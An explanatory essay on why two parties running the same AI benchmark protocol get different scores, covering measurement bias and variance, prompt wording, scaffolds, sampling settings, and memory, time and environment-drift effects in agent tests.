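# Which sources of variance a standardized AI evaluation protocol can remove

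## Why two parties following one protocol get different scores

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for marking the model's answers. Developers run benchmarks on their own models, and government institutes and private firms run them as outside evaluators. When a law, a contract or a company's safety policy bases a decision on the result, a second party will often want to rerun the test, and the two scores will seldom match.

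Suppose two agencies test the same model for skill at breaking into computer systems. They have agreed that a score of 60% or more calls for extra safeguards, and both follow the same protocol, a written specification of how to test a model. The first agency reports 62% and the second reports 58%. The developer has to add the safeguards under the first result but not the second.

The two agencies may get different scores even if neither made a mistake. Laboratories that test fuel or cement have the same problem, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers it in *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023). The standard is based on the premise that tests on presumably identical items, in presumably identical circumstances, generally give different results, because nobody can control every factor that influences a measurement. A result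 slightly above or below a specified value may therefore reflect only random error.

In late 2024, the US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes each ran Meta's open model Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the US and Singapore teams used the same eight examples. Their scores still differed. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they set different limits on how much the model could write. This was a fairly easy case, because anyone with the code could find both causes and a sentence or two in a protocol would have prevented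 them.

Other causes can't be found by reading the code. Two agencies that disagree about a score need to know which differences a better protocol would remove. For the rest, they need a tolerance, which is the largest difference between two parties' scores that they agree to treat as ordinary variation.

### What a score averages over

Each attempt at a task earns a mark, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the score is the average of the marks. With N tasks and K runs of each task:

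score = (sum of all N × K marks) / (N × K)

Suppose two agencies each run each of 200 tasks five times. The first agency counts 620 successes in 1,000 attempts, and the second counts 580.

Models that behave very differently can have the same average score. One model might always solve 124 of the 200 tasks and always fail the other 76, while another might have a 62% chance of success on every task. Both have an expected score of 62%. The first model would get exactly the same score if the agency ran the same tasks again, but its score could change on a new set of 200, which might contain more or fewer tasks it can solve. The second model's score would vary a little from run to run, and using new tasks of the same kind would not increase that variation.

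Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, writes the total variance of a mark as the variance between tasks plus the average variance within a task. In both examples the total is 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24, but it lies entirely between tasks for the first model and entirely within tasks for the second. Real models fall between these two. Variance within tasks causes run-to-run variance, which is how much the result varies when one party repeats the same task with the same model and setup. Variance between tasks causes task-sampling variance, which exists because a test uses a finite set of the many tasks it could have used.

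Whether task-sampling variance matters depends on what the threshold means. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A threshold of 60% on a specific set of 200 tasks concerns benchmark accuracy, so task-sampling variance doesn't matter. It does matter if the threshold is about skill at breaking into computer systems, because that concerns generalized accuracy, and the score depends partly on which tasks happened to be chosen.

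### What a protocol specifies

In 2026 the ten-member government network behind the Llama exercise, by then renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), published guidance for outside evaluators. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a protocol as the full set of operational procedures in an evaluation, covering which tasks to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score the responses. Choices about querying include the temperature, which governs how much chance enters the model's selection of each next piece of text, the amount of reasoning the model may do before it answers, and the number of attempts at each task.

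The 1994 edition of the ISO standard calls for a written document that describes in full detail how to carry out the measurement, to eliminate differences between laboratories as far as possible. Where pronounced differences remain, ISO first suspects that the document lacks detail. That explanation fits the Llama exercise well, but it fits less well when the cause is something neither agency can see or set.

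### Variance and bias

A bathroom scale shows how variance differs from bias. Someone who steps on it five times may read 70.1, 69.8, 70.3, 70.0 and 69.9 kilograms, and that scatter is variance. If the needle rests at one kilogram when the scale is empty, all five readings are a kilogram too high, and taking more readings would not correct the error. This error is bias, the gap between the value that repeated readings average out to and the true value.

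ISO splits the bias in measurements made by several parties into two parts. One part comes from the method and affects every laboratory that uses it. ISO's example is a procedure for measuring sulfur that consistently fails to extract all the sulfur from a compound, so it gives low results in every laboratory. The AI counterpart is a shared bias, an error that all parties make because the protocol fixes the same choice for all of them. Many evaluations use a grader model, a language model that scores the answers of the model under test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), warns that a grader counting a model's refusals may systematically misclassify answers and skew the count. If the protocol prescribes that grader, it can skew every party's count in the same direction.

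The other part belongs to the individual laboratory. ISO's term is the "laboratory component of bias", and the plainer name is party offset: a lasting difference between one party's scores and another's, which more runs do not shrink. Put together,

reported score = true value + shared bias + party offset + random error

Suppose the model's true score on the 200 tasks is 63%, and the prescribed grader rejects enough correct answers to lower both agencies' scores by three points. Server differences add one point to the first agency's score and subtract one from the second's. Chance then shifts each score by another point in the same direction.

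| | True value | Shared bias | Party offset | Random error | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agency | 63 | −3 | +1 | +1 | 62 |
| Second agency | 63 | −3 | −1 | −1 | 58 |

The two agencies' scores differ by four points, two from the offsets and two from chance. The true value and the shared bias are the same in both rows, so they cancel in the subtraction. With unlimited runs, the agencies would report 61% and 59%, still two points apart. If they then found and removed the offsets, both would report 60%, which is three points too low because of the shared bias.

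Parties cannot detect a bias they share by comparing scores, and a true value to compare against is hard to find. ISO explains that in practice laboratories use an accepted reference value instead, which may come from scientific theory, a certifying body or collaborative experiments. If none of these is available, they use the mean of a specified population of measurements. For a language model's skill at breaking into computer systems, there is seldom anything better than this mean, which includes the shared bias.

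### Repeatability and reproducibility

ISO defines two conditions for measuring scatter in results. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same operator applies the same method to identical items, in the same place, with the same equipment, within a short time. For an AI test, this means one agency rerunning the protocol on the same setup, preferably on the same day. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different operators in different facilities apply the same method to identical items using different equipment. Almost everything else may also change, including the date.

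Repeatability and reproducibility are the two extremes, with repeatability giving the least variation and reproducibility the most. An agency that repeats its own test a month later on new servers falls between them, so the label alone is not enough to describe the conditions. Under the international vocabulary of measurement kept by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a specification should state, as far as practical, which conditions changed and which did not.

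Evaluators can easily confuse repeatability with reproducibility. An agency that runs a benchmark five times in an afternoon and reports the scatter has measured repeatability. Its error bar leaves out the agency's own offset because that was the same in all five runs. When a second agency's score falls outside the error bar, it may look as though somebody made a mistake or the model changed, though the ordinary difference between two laboratories would explain it.

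### Four ways to treat a source of variation

The parties can *fix* a source of variance by specifying it in the protocol. A recipe that asks for 250 grams of flour gives more consistent bread than one that asks for two cups. An AI test protocol can likewise set the exact wording of the prompt, the temperature and the number of attempts. Fixing a setting completely removes the variation it causes, provided the protocol specifies it and every party can control it. But it can also introduce a shared bias. NAAIMES points out that a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one, and two agencies that both use the poor prompt will agree on a score that is too low. How strictly to fix the prompt therefore depends on whether the agencies want to compare models under equal conditions or find out the most that one model can do.

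Two parties can also cancel a source of variance by sharing it. Two pupils can compare marks if they sat the same exam paper, even if it happened to be easy, but not if they sat papers from different years. NIST's *Randomized block designs* describes engineers who want to compare four treatments of silicon wafers but cannot make every furnace run alike. They can put one wafer of each treatment into every run, so that whatever is peculiar about a run affects all four treatments. Two agencies do the same when they use one list of tasks, or send their answers to one running copy of a grader model. The difference between their scores becomes less noisy, but any peculiarity of the list or grader still affects each score.

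When a source of variation can be neither fixed nor shared, averaging repeated runs can reduce its effect. Language models are unusually well suited to this because, as Wang notes, a model can answer the same question afresh many times, whereas a person cannot completely forget the first attempt. Quadrupling the number of independent runs halves the random error, but a hundred runs through one misconfigured server all repeat the same fault. NIST advises experimenters to "block what you can, randomize what you cannot", where blocking means the furnace arrangement. Randomizing the order of runs, or spreading them over several days and machines, turns some lasting influences into random ones, which averaging can then reduce.

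The agencies can only *monitor* some sources of variance, because the protocol cannot remove them. For example, a company that hosts a model may change the software behind it in the middle of a test. The agencies cannot forbid the change, and if they test in different weeks, it may affect their results differently. Averaging the runs from before and after the change would combine results from two different systems. Instead, the agencies can put the same small set of questions to the model at regular intervals and watch for a shift in its answers. They can then set aside or rerun the affected results.

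### How access changes the treatment

The treatment available depends a good deal on how a party reaches the model. For comparing scores, the practical distinction is who runs the servers. Writers on AI auditing usually classify access by how much the auditor can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) contrasts black-box access, where the auditor can only send queries and read the outputs, with white-box access, where the auditor can observe the system's internal workings without restriction. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats access as a scale on which, resources aside, stronger access brings the auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system from scratch.

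A party that has the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can run it on its own machines. It chooses the hardware, the software that runs the model and the numerical precision, and it can keep them all unchanged throughout the test. A protocol can specify each one. A party that uses a hosted endpoint, meaning the network address that receives requests and the hardware and software behind it, controls its tasks, its prompts and any settings the provider exposes. The provider controls the rest. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks, makes much the same distinction between benchmark setup, which evaluators control, and model access, which they often do not.

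Two agencies that have a model's weights can, for example, fix its numerical precision in one line of the protocol. If they call an endpoint, they can try to get the same precision by using the same provider during the same days, and otherwise they can only watch for signs of a change. NAAIMES cautions that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. ISO requires samples to be identical when they leave for the laboratories and still identical when measured. Agencies with the weights can check that they are testing the same model by comparing their files byte for byte, but those calling an endpoint can compare little more than the model's name.

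NAAIMES warns that evaluators who host a model themselves, in particular, may unknowingly test a degraded version, for example because of a bug in the serving software or the wrong template for formatting conversations. It recommends trying a small set of tasks first and investigating any large departure from the developer's published scores. Evaluators who have the weights can at least look for the fault and fix it.

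There is also a case for testing through the endpoint, since that is what customers use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice, though "guaranteed" is too strong if the provider can change the system the day after the test. If the agencies' 60% threshold applies to the service on sale, the provider's configuration is part of what they are measuring, and a carefully built private copy may not reproduce it. That configuration is a source of error if the threshold applies to what the model itself can do. The protocol has to specify which of these the threshold applies to, especially when only one agency holds the weights.

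## Prompts, scaffolds and sampling settings

A written protocol works best on the choices that evaluators make themselves, such as the wording of the prompt, the software around the model and the settings they send with each request. Even a simple test involves many of these choices. Every run of GPQA-Diamond uses the same 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each, but Epoch AI found that four software libraries present them differently. The differences include the system message, an instruction that comes before the question and applies to the whole conversation.

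| Library | Instruction | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness (EleutherAI) | Give the correct answer, thinking step by step | None | 0 for hosted models |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | Think step by step and end with "Answer:" and a letter | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Give the final answer as A, B, C or D | None | 1.0 |
| openbench (Groq) | End with "Answer:" and a letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

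Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and got average scores between 74% and 80% on a 198-question test, a difference of about 12 questions. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI repeated the test with a single setup. The prompt may still have had an effect of a point or two, which this test is too small to distinguish from chance.

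### How much the wording matters

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) repeated each test enough times to detect small effects. Three models answered 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, under four prompts and three temperatures, with eight runs of each combination. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% with the worst prompt to 85.3% with the best.

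A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses to it were incomplete. Messing excluded this prompt, because scoring the incomplete responses as wrong would have raised the share of error variance due to the prompt from about 3% to 70%. Leaving out one instruction can therefore add far more variance than the choice between two complete prompts. A protocol should specify the prompt, the output limit and the rule for extracting the answer together, and the agencies should try the combination on a few questions before the full test.

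Older models were much more sensitive to prompt wording. Messing cites 2024 work by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting choices alone changed accuracy by as much as 76 points. Epoch AI believes the prompt now typically has a small effect on how reasoning models score on simple benchmarks.

Newer models still lose accuracy when prompts contain typos or irregular spacing. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The most harmful typo or spacing change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3, though GPT-5 was using minimal reasoning. The most harmful paraphrase lowered their accuracy by 0.4 and 5.7 points respectively.

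These figures probably overstate how much two agencies' results would differ. Agencies copy their questions from a file, so they seldom introduce typos. Each figure also comes from the worst of several variants, and the researchers ran each variant once, so some of the drop is due to chance. Stray quotation marks or blank lines around a prompt are more realistic, because a template can easily add them. They lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 1.9 points and GPT-5's by 0.8, but lowered the score of the small open model Llama 3.1 8B by 21.6. A protocol should therefore include the exact prompt file, because a description would leave details such as blank lines unspecified.

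### Limits, retries and refusals

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a request usually sets a maximum number of output tokens. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, this reasoning counts toward the maximum, so a model given a low limit can stop before it answers. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, from the developer of the Kimi models, gives a limit for each benchmark, including 16,384 tokens for a test of reading text in images and 98,304 for a mathematics competition.

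Tests of AI agents, which use tools to work through a task in many steps, usually need a time limit as well. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 50 minutes for each of 642 software problems and graded whatever code existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 problems, but its code passed on 65 of them. If the researchers had counted unfinished runs as failures, its score would have fallen from about 95% to 85%. Two agencies using the same 50-minute limit could therefore report very different scores if the protocol didn't specify how to grade unfinished runs.

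A protocol also needs a rule for retrying failed requests. When Epoch AI compared companies that host models, it retried each failed request up to three times and counted any remaining errors as wrong answers. For its published benchmark scores, it makes sure that no errors remain except in extreme cases. Suppose a model solves 62% of tasks, but server errors interrupt 5% of the attempts. An agency will report about 62% if it reruns the interrupted attempts and about 59% if it counts them as failures. If safeguards are required at 60%, this rule alone could determine whether the developer has to add them.

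A retry rule can also inflate scores. If an agency allowed a second attempt after every failure, a model with a 62% chance of success on each attempt would score about 86%. Allowing retries only after server faults avoids this, provided the agencies can tell these faults from the model's own failures.

Refusals matter most in tests of dangerous skills. Anthropic runs safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2 that decline some requests, and users can choose to have one of two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5, answer a declined request. An agency that left this option on during a hacking test would report a score that partly reflected an older model's answers. The protocol should require agencies to turn the option off and specify whether a refusal counts as a failure. Counting it as a failure makes sense if the threshold applies to the service on sale. If the threshold applies to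 what the model can do, agencies should report refusals separately, because they reveal little about its abilities.

### Scaffolds

In an agent test, most of these rules are part of a scaffold, the software that gives a model instructions, tools and a loop in which to act. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), a scaffold determines what the model sees at each step, how it calls tools, how the software reads the model's output, and when to retry, summarize earlier steps or stop.

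Epoch AI considers the scaffold the biggest single influence on the overall result of an agent test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports a similar effect on the harder SWE-bench Pro, where Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the problems in a standardized scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

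The effect can be much smaller. Dan and colleagues ran three open models in three scaffolds. One, mini-swe-agent, gives the model a single command-line tool and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such time limit.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
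| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 points |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 points |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 points |

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the problems in every scaffold, so their scores could vary little between scaffolds. Inkling's scores could vary more, and the gap between them is close to the gaps Epoch AI found. If a scaffold made no difference for one model, two agencies can't assume it will make none for the next.

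Small tests can exaggerate the effect of a scaffold change. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one scaffold option moved GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks by 27 points, or four tasks. But when the researchers reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 without changing anything, its score moved by two tasks, so chance could explain a good part of GPT-4o's four-task difference.

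*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared eight models and four scaffolds across many benchmarks. The gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffold, which is reassuring for someone choosing between models. Scaffolds are still a concern when two agencies test the same model, because the scaffold may be the main difference between their tests.

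Evaluators can remove differences caused by scaffolds by running the same scaffold version with the same tools and limits. The version number belongs in the protocol because a new release can change the instructions or tools. Dan and colleagues, for instance, list their scaffolds as mini-swe-agent 2.4.6, Pi 0.85.0 and OpenCode 1.18.29.

### Sampling settings on hosted models

Besides the temperature, evaluators can often set top-p, which removes the least likely candidates for each next token. Both settings can affect a score. After users reported odd benchmark results for Kimi K2 Thinking, Kimi traced a significant portion of them to wrong sampling settings. Its own endpoint now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 whenever the model reasons.

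Other providers have also taken these settings away from users, so a protocol that prescribes temperature 0 may be impossible to follow. Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to omit temperature and top-p. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only temperature allowed in requests to the previous version. A user on OpenAI's developer forum reports in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* that more of the company's reasoning models now accept a temperature, but only with reasoning switched off.

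Google deprecated temperature and top-p in July 2026. Schmalbach reports in a post, citing Google's migration guide, that Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite accept requests containing these settings but ignore them. This is worse for a protocol than an error message, because an agency's log would show temperature 0 for a run that the provider sampled in some other way. Google's documentation is also inconsistent, since the sample request for Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* still sets a temperature of 0 and a seed, the number that starts the random choices.

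When a provider enforces the value of a setting, two agencies lose little comparability because both get the same value. They need to agree on the reasoning effort, which governs how much a model reasons before it answers. If a request omits it, Claude Fable 5.2 uses high effort and Claude Opus 5.5 uses medium. A protocol should state the effort for every model, even where it matches the default. Epoch AI found that the effort setting was lost on one route to a hosted model, so it's also worth checking that a higher effort produces longer reasoning.

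### Settings that nobody wrote down

Some differences arise even when both agencies follow every line of the protocol. A chat template is a short piece of code that comes with a model and joins the system message and the question into the single text the model reads. The template for Meta's Llama 3.2 also inserts a date into the system message.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared a model's output on different kinds of graphics processor, using temperature 0 and the same settings throughout. When a round of tests ran over two calendar days, the date in the model's input changed on the second day. As a result, outputs that would otherwise have matched diverged between processors on up to 37.6% of prompts. A researcher who didn't know about the date could easily have blamed the hardware. The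 figure counts changes in the text of an answer, many of which may not affect the score.

Cooper and colleagues solved the problem by setting the date to a fixed value. The templates of the other two models they tested contain no date, so anyone developing a protocol on those models would have had no reason to mention one. Agencies that have the weights can find such hidden differences by saving the full text the template produces and comparing their copies character by character. Agencies that use an endpoint can't see this text, so the best they can do is test on the same days.

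The interface used to send a request can also affect scores. Many providers accept both OpenAI's older Chat Completions format and a format of their own. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports improvements of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer format. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark. The protocol should specify the interface, because two agencies could otherwise get different scores with the same prompt and settings.

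### What a fixed prompt leaves behind

Suppose the agencies testing for hacking skill have five reasonable prompts to choose from. With unlimited runs, the model would score 56%, 59%, 61%, 63% and 66% under them. Both agencies will report about 56% if the protocol fixes the first prompt and about 66% if it fixes the last, and only the higher score would require the developer to add safeguards. The agencies agree in both cases because they share the bias introduced by the choice of prompt.

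More runs would only narrow the error bar around 56% or 66%. Messing shows the same effect in a simulation with human votes on pairs of AI answers. With 2,000 pairs, error bars based on one prompt and one grader model contained the correct value only 78% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

The agencies can reduce this bias by putting all five prompts in the protocol. If they had planned to run each of 200 tasks five times, they can use each prompt once per task and still make only 1,000 attempts. Both should then get a score near 61%. Their results remain comparable because they use the same five prompts, and they also learn how much the score depends on the prompt.

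How much the bias shrinks depends on the number of prompts. If V prompts are a random sample of those that evaluators might reasonably write, then

variance of the average due to prompts = (variance between prompts) / V

The five scores above have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, so the score from a single prompt would typically differ from the average over all reasonable prompts by about that much. Averaging over five prompts reduces the typical error to 3.8 / √5, or 1.7 points. Real samples will be less random than this calculation assumes, because one team often writes all the prompts and may repeat the same weakness in each. Messing adds that the prompt variants must keep the same task, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring, or they will measure different things.

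An average is also the wrong figure if the agencies want to know the most the model can do. For that, they need the prompt that scores 66%. Picking the highest of five measured scores would favor a prompt that scored well by chance, so they should choose the prompt on one set of tasks and measure its score on another. *Harness-Bench* (2026) applied this method to seven scaffolds and ten models. In all 20 repetitions, choosing a scaffold separately for each model gave more full-credit answers on new tasks than using one scaffold for all ten.

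A single scaffold can also favor some models over others. Kimi K3 scored about seven points lower in Claude Code than its own average and the scaffold's average would predict. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, work out what this does to a ranking of models. They measure reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a ranking would stay the same under new tasks and scaffolds. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a benchmark rises to

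A / (A + B / n)

where A is the variance between models, B is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better, and n is the number of scaffolds. Adding tasks does nothing to B; only adding scaffolds reduces its effect. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the benchmarks they studied by at most about 0.10.

The formula leaves out any effect a scaffold has on all models equally, because lowering every score by five points doesn't change the ranking. Those five points do matter when the agencies test one model against a threshold such as 60%, so they have even more reason to use several scaffolds there. The exception is a finished product that comes with its own scaffold, which the agencies should test with that scaffold alone because it is part of what they want to measure.

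### Temperature 0 and fixed seeds

Evaluators often set the temperature to 0 or fix the seed, where the provider allows it, to make their runs agree. Either method can reduce the variation between runs, but neither improves the estimate of the model's ability.

The model gives each candidate token i a number zᵢ, and the temperature T turns these numbers into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / (sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all candidates j)

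As the temperature T approaches 0, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest logit. Suppose a model answers two questions with a single letter each. At temperature 1, it gives the correct letter a probability of 45% on the first question and gives one wrong letter 40%. On the second question, these two probabilities are swapped. Over many runs, the model will average 42.5%. At temperature 0, it will get the first question right and the second wrong every time, so it will always score 50%.

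That 50% is the share of questions on which the model's first choice is correct. Measuring this is legitimate, but the result differs from the success rate that users at temperature 1 would see, and it doesn't show how close both questions were. Messing points out that in long answers, always taking the most likely token can also commit a model to an early reasoning step that doesn't reflect the answers it would usually reach.

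Fixing the seed repeats one draw from the model's output probabilities without changing them. Two agencies that use the same seed may therefore get the same score, but another seed could have given both a different one. Before they can set a tolerance, they need to run many seeds to measure how much the score varies. Even with a fixed seed, the output may not repeat. Google Cloud promises only a "best effort" to return the same response (*adjust parameter values*), and small differences in processor arithmetic can change the output even at temperature 0.

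Temperature 0 is more useful for checking whether two setups are the same. Because it removes random sampling, a difference between two outputs points to a difference in the text, software or hardware. The agencies can run a few questions at temperature 0 before the test, then return to the normal temperature for scoring.

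## Computing resources and software environments in agent tests

In an agent test, the model uses the evaluator's computer to do the task, whereas in a multiple-choice test the computer only delivers the questions and marks the answers. An agent installs software packages, runs programs and reads their output before deciding what to do next. If memory runs out or a download stalls, the agent may fail a task it would have solved on another machine.

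Evaluators usually run each attempt in its own container, an isolated environment with its own files and a share of the machine's memory and processors. They create the container from an image, a saved copy of the task's starting files and programs. Two agencies that use the same model, prompt and scaffold can still get different scores because their containers differ.

### Memory limits

Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks and recommends memory and processing power for each. When Anthropic ran the benchmark on its own servers, the scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

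Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) traces the mismatch to two settings. The guaranteed allocation is the memory reserved for a container in advance, and the kill limit is the memory use at which the system shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended figure, so the system would shut down a container with a recommended 2 gigabytes if it briefly needed 2.1. The company that ran containers for the leaderboard let them exceed the figure temporarily. The specification that both followed did not cover how to enforce the limit.

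Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource configurations, from strict enforcement to no cap at all, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. It reports these results for three of them:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
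| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the limits had no effect on the score. Up to three times the recommended amount, extra memory mostly prevented crashes, and most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose by almost 4 points, while errors fell by only 1.6 points. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded, those successes would explain less than half of the gain.

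Memory limits can affect agent test results because some approaches work only on a large machine. In one task, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing a large set of data science packages, which uses up a small machine's memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. Both approaches can succeed under a generous limit, but a tight limit favors the second.

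The effect of computing resources on scores depends on the tasks. In SWE-bench, agents fix faults in existing software. Anthropic ran 227 of its problems ten times each and found that five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. These tasks need relatively little memory.

Anthropic recommends that a protocol specify both settings for each task, and that evaluators set the kill limit so that scores differ from those under the strict limit by no more than chance variation. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a limit of three times the recommended amount. Two agencies should still use exactly the same multiple, because a p-value of 0.40 doesn't show that the effect is zero. Scores in this range differed by almost 2 points, enough to move a model from 59% to 61%.

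The right limit on computing resources also depends on what the threshold is for. If the agencies want to know whether a model could help someone break into computer systems, a tight limit may understate the danger, because an attacker can rent a bigger machine.

### Time limits

Removing both the memory and time limits from Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised scores by about 5 to 10 points, according to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026). Most of the gain came from a few tasks that repeatedly ran out of time under the limits and reliably succeeded without them.

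Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that more than half of failed attempts on the repaired Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended at the time limit. Under the normal limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard scaffold. Extending the limits to 32 times their original length closed most of this gap and reduced a 30-point gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini to 5 points, so some of the apparent scaffold effect is a difference in speed.

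Changing a test's limits can invalidate a comparison even when everyone acts in good faith. In 2025 OpenBlock Labs submitted a score that would have topped the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, but the company had given the agent 30 minutes for every task, and most tasks had a five-minute limit. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains that the maintainers withdrew the entry until the company reran the test with the correct limits and took first place again.

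Identical limits do not give agencies equal test conditions if one has a slower connection to the model. Suppose a task needs 40 requests to the model and has a 15-minute limit. An agent that waits 15 seconds per request finishes in 10 minutes, but at 25 seconds it needs almost 17 minutes and fails. Anthropic says it tested Claude Mythos Preview through a production endpoint because an agent completes fewer steps per task on a slower one. The model's score rose from 82% to 92.1% when Anthropic both extended the limits to four hours and used the repaired tasks, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra time.

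*Roboclock* (2026), a more extreme case from robotics, counts a model's response time against the time available for a task. Gemini 4 Argon's success rate rose from 1.0% to 8.2% when the provider's speed rose from 22 to 36 tokens per second.

Time limits matter much less in Terminal-Bench 4.0 than in earlier versions. Its maintainers followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with a large surplus of resources and then choosing settings that didn't affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit. Terminal-Bench reports that frontier models rarely or never reach it, though Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on the full test, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, so long limits can also make a test expensive.

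### Environments that change after release

Because of environment drift, an agency that repeats a test six months later may be running a different test, even if nobody has edited the protocol. A task may tell the agent to download a package, query a public service or read a web page, and any of these can change or disappear.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 used fixed, prebuilt images, but its containers had internet access. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, although people and language models had reviewed the tasks before release. They classify 12 of the 28 as drifted, whereas Terminal-Bench (2026) counted nine when it announced the repairs. Some tasks had more than one type of defect:

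| Defect | Tasks | Likely effect on two agencies' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and marking program disagree | 16 | Same error for both |
| Something outside the task changed | 12 | Different errors if they test at different times |
| Too little memory or time, or a faulty setup | 8 | Different errors if their machines differ |

In one task of the first type, the marking program required the agent to leave a database file completely unchanged, but the instructions didn't mention this. Two agencies using this program would wrongly fail the same solutions, so their results would share a bias.

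Repairing the tasks raised scores by up to 12 points and moved some agents by up to three places in the ranking, though the overall order of the 19 agents stayed much the same. Most of the change came from five tasks in which the marking program had been rejecting valid solutions. Drift can raise a score as well as lower it. Of the eight tasks whose only defect was drift, six had a lower success rate after repair, one had a higher rate and one didn't change. Most of these changes were about five points or less and could be due to chance. The largest was a fall from 53% to 37%, in a task where a broken environment had left the marking program without a correct answer to compare against, so it accepted wrong answers.

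Language models were poor at spotting drift in the audit. The cheaper models that reviewed the tasks often disagreed about which ones had drifted, so Buchanan and colleagues relied on rerunning each task's reference solution, which was already known to be correct. If it no longer passes, something has changed. Two agencies can run the same check just before they test, though it won't catch a change that affects only a package the reference solution doesn't use.

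The reference solution also helps set resource limits. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired tasks with too few resources, they generally allowed at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and marking program needed.

### Freezing the environment

Agencies can prevent much of this variation by sharing prebuilt images instead of instructions for building them. Epoch AI explains that SWE-bench's build instructions generally don't specify exact package versions. For example, one task asks for version 3.3.2 or later of a package, so an image built today may contain a newer version than one built last year. Epoch AI published prebuilt images for 2,290 of the 2,294 tasks.

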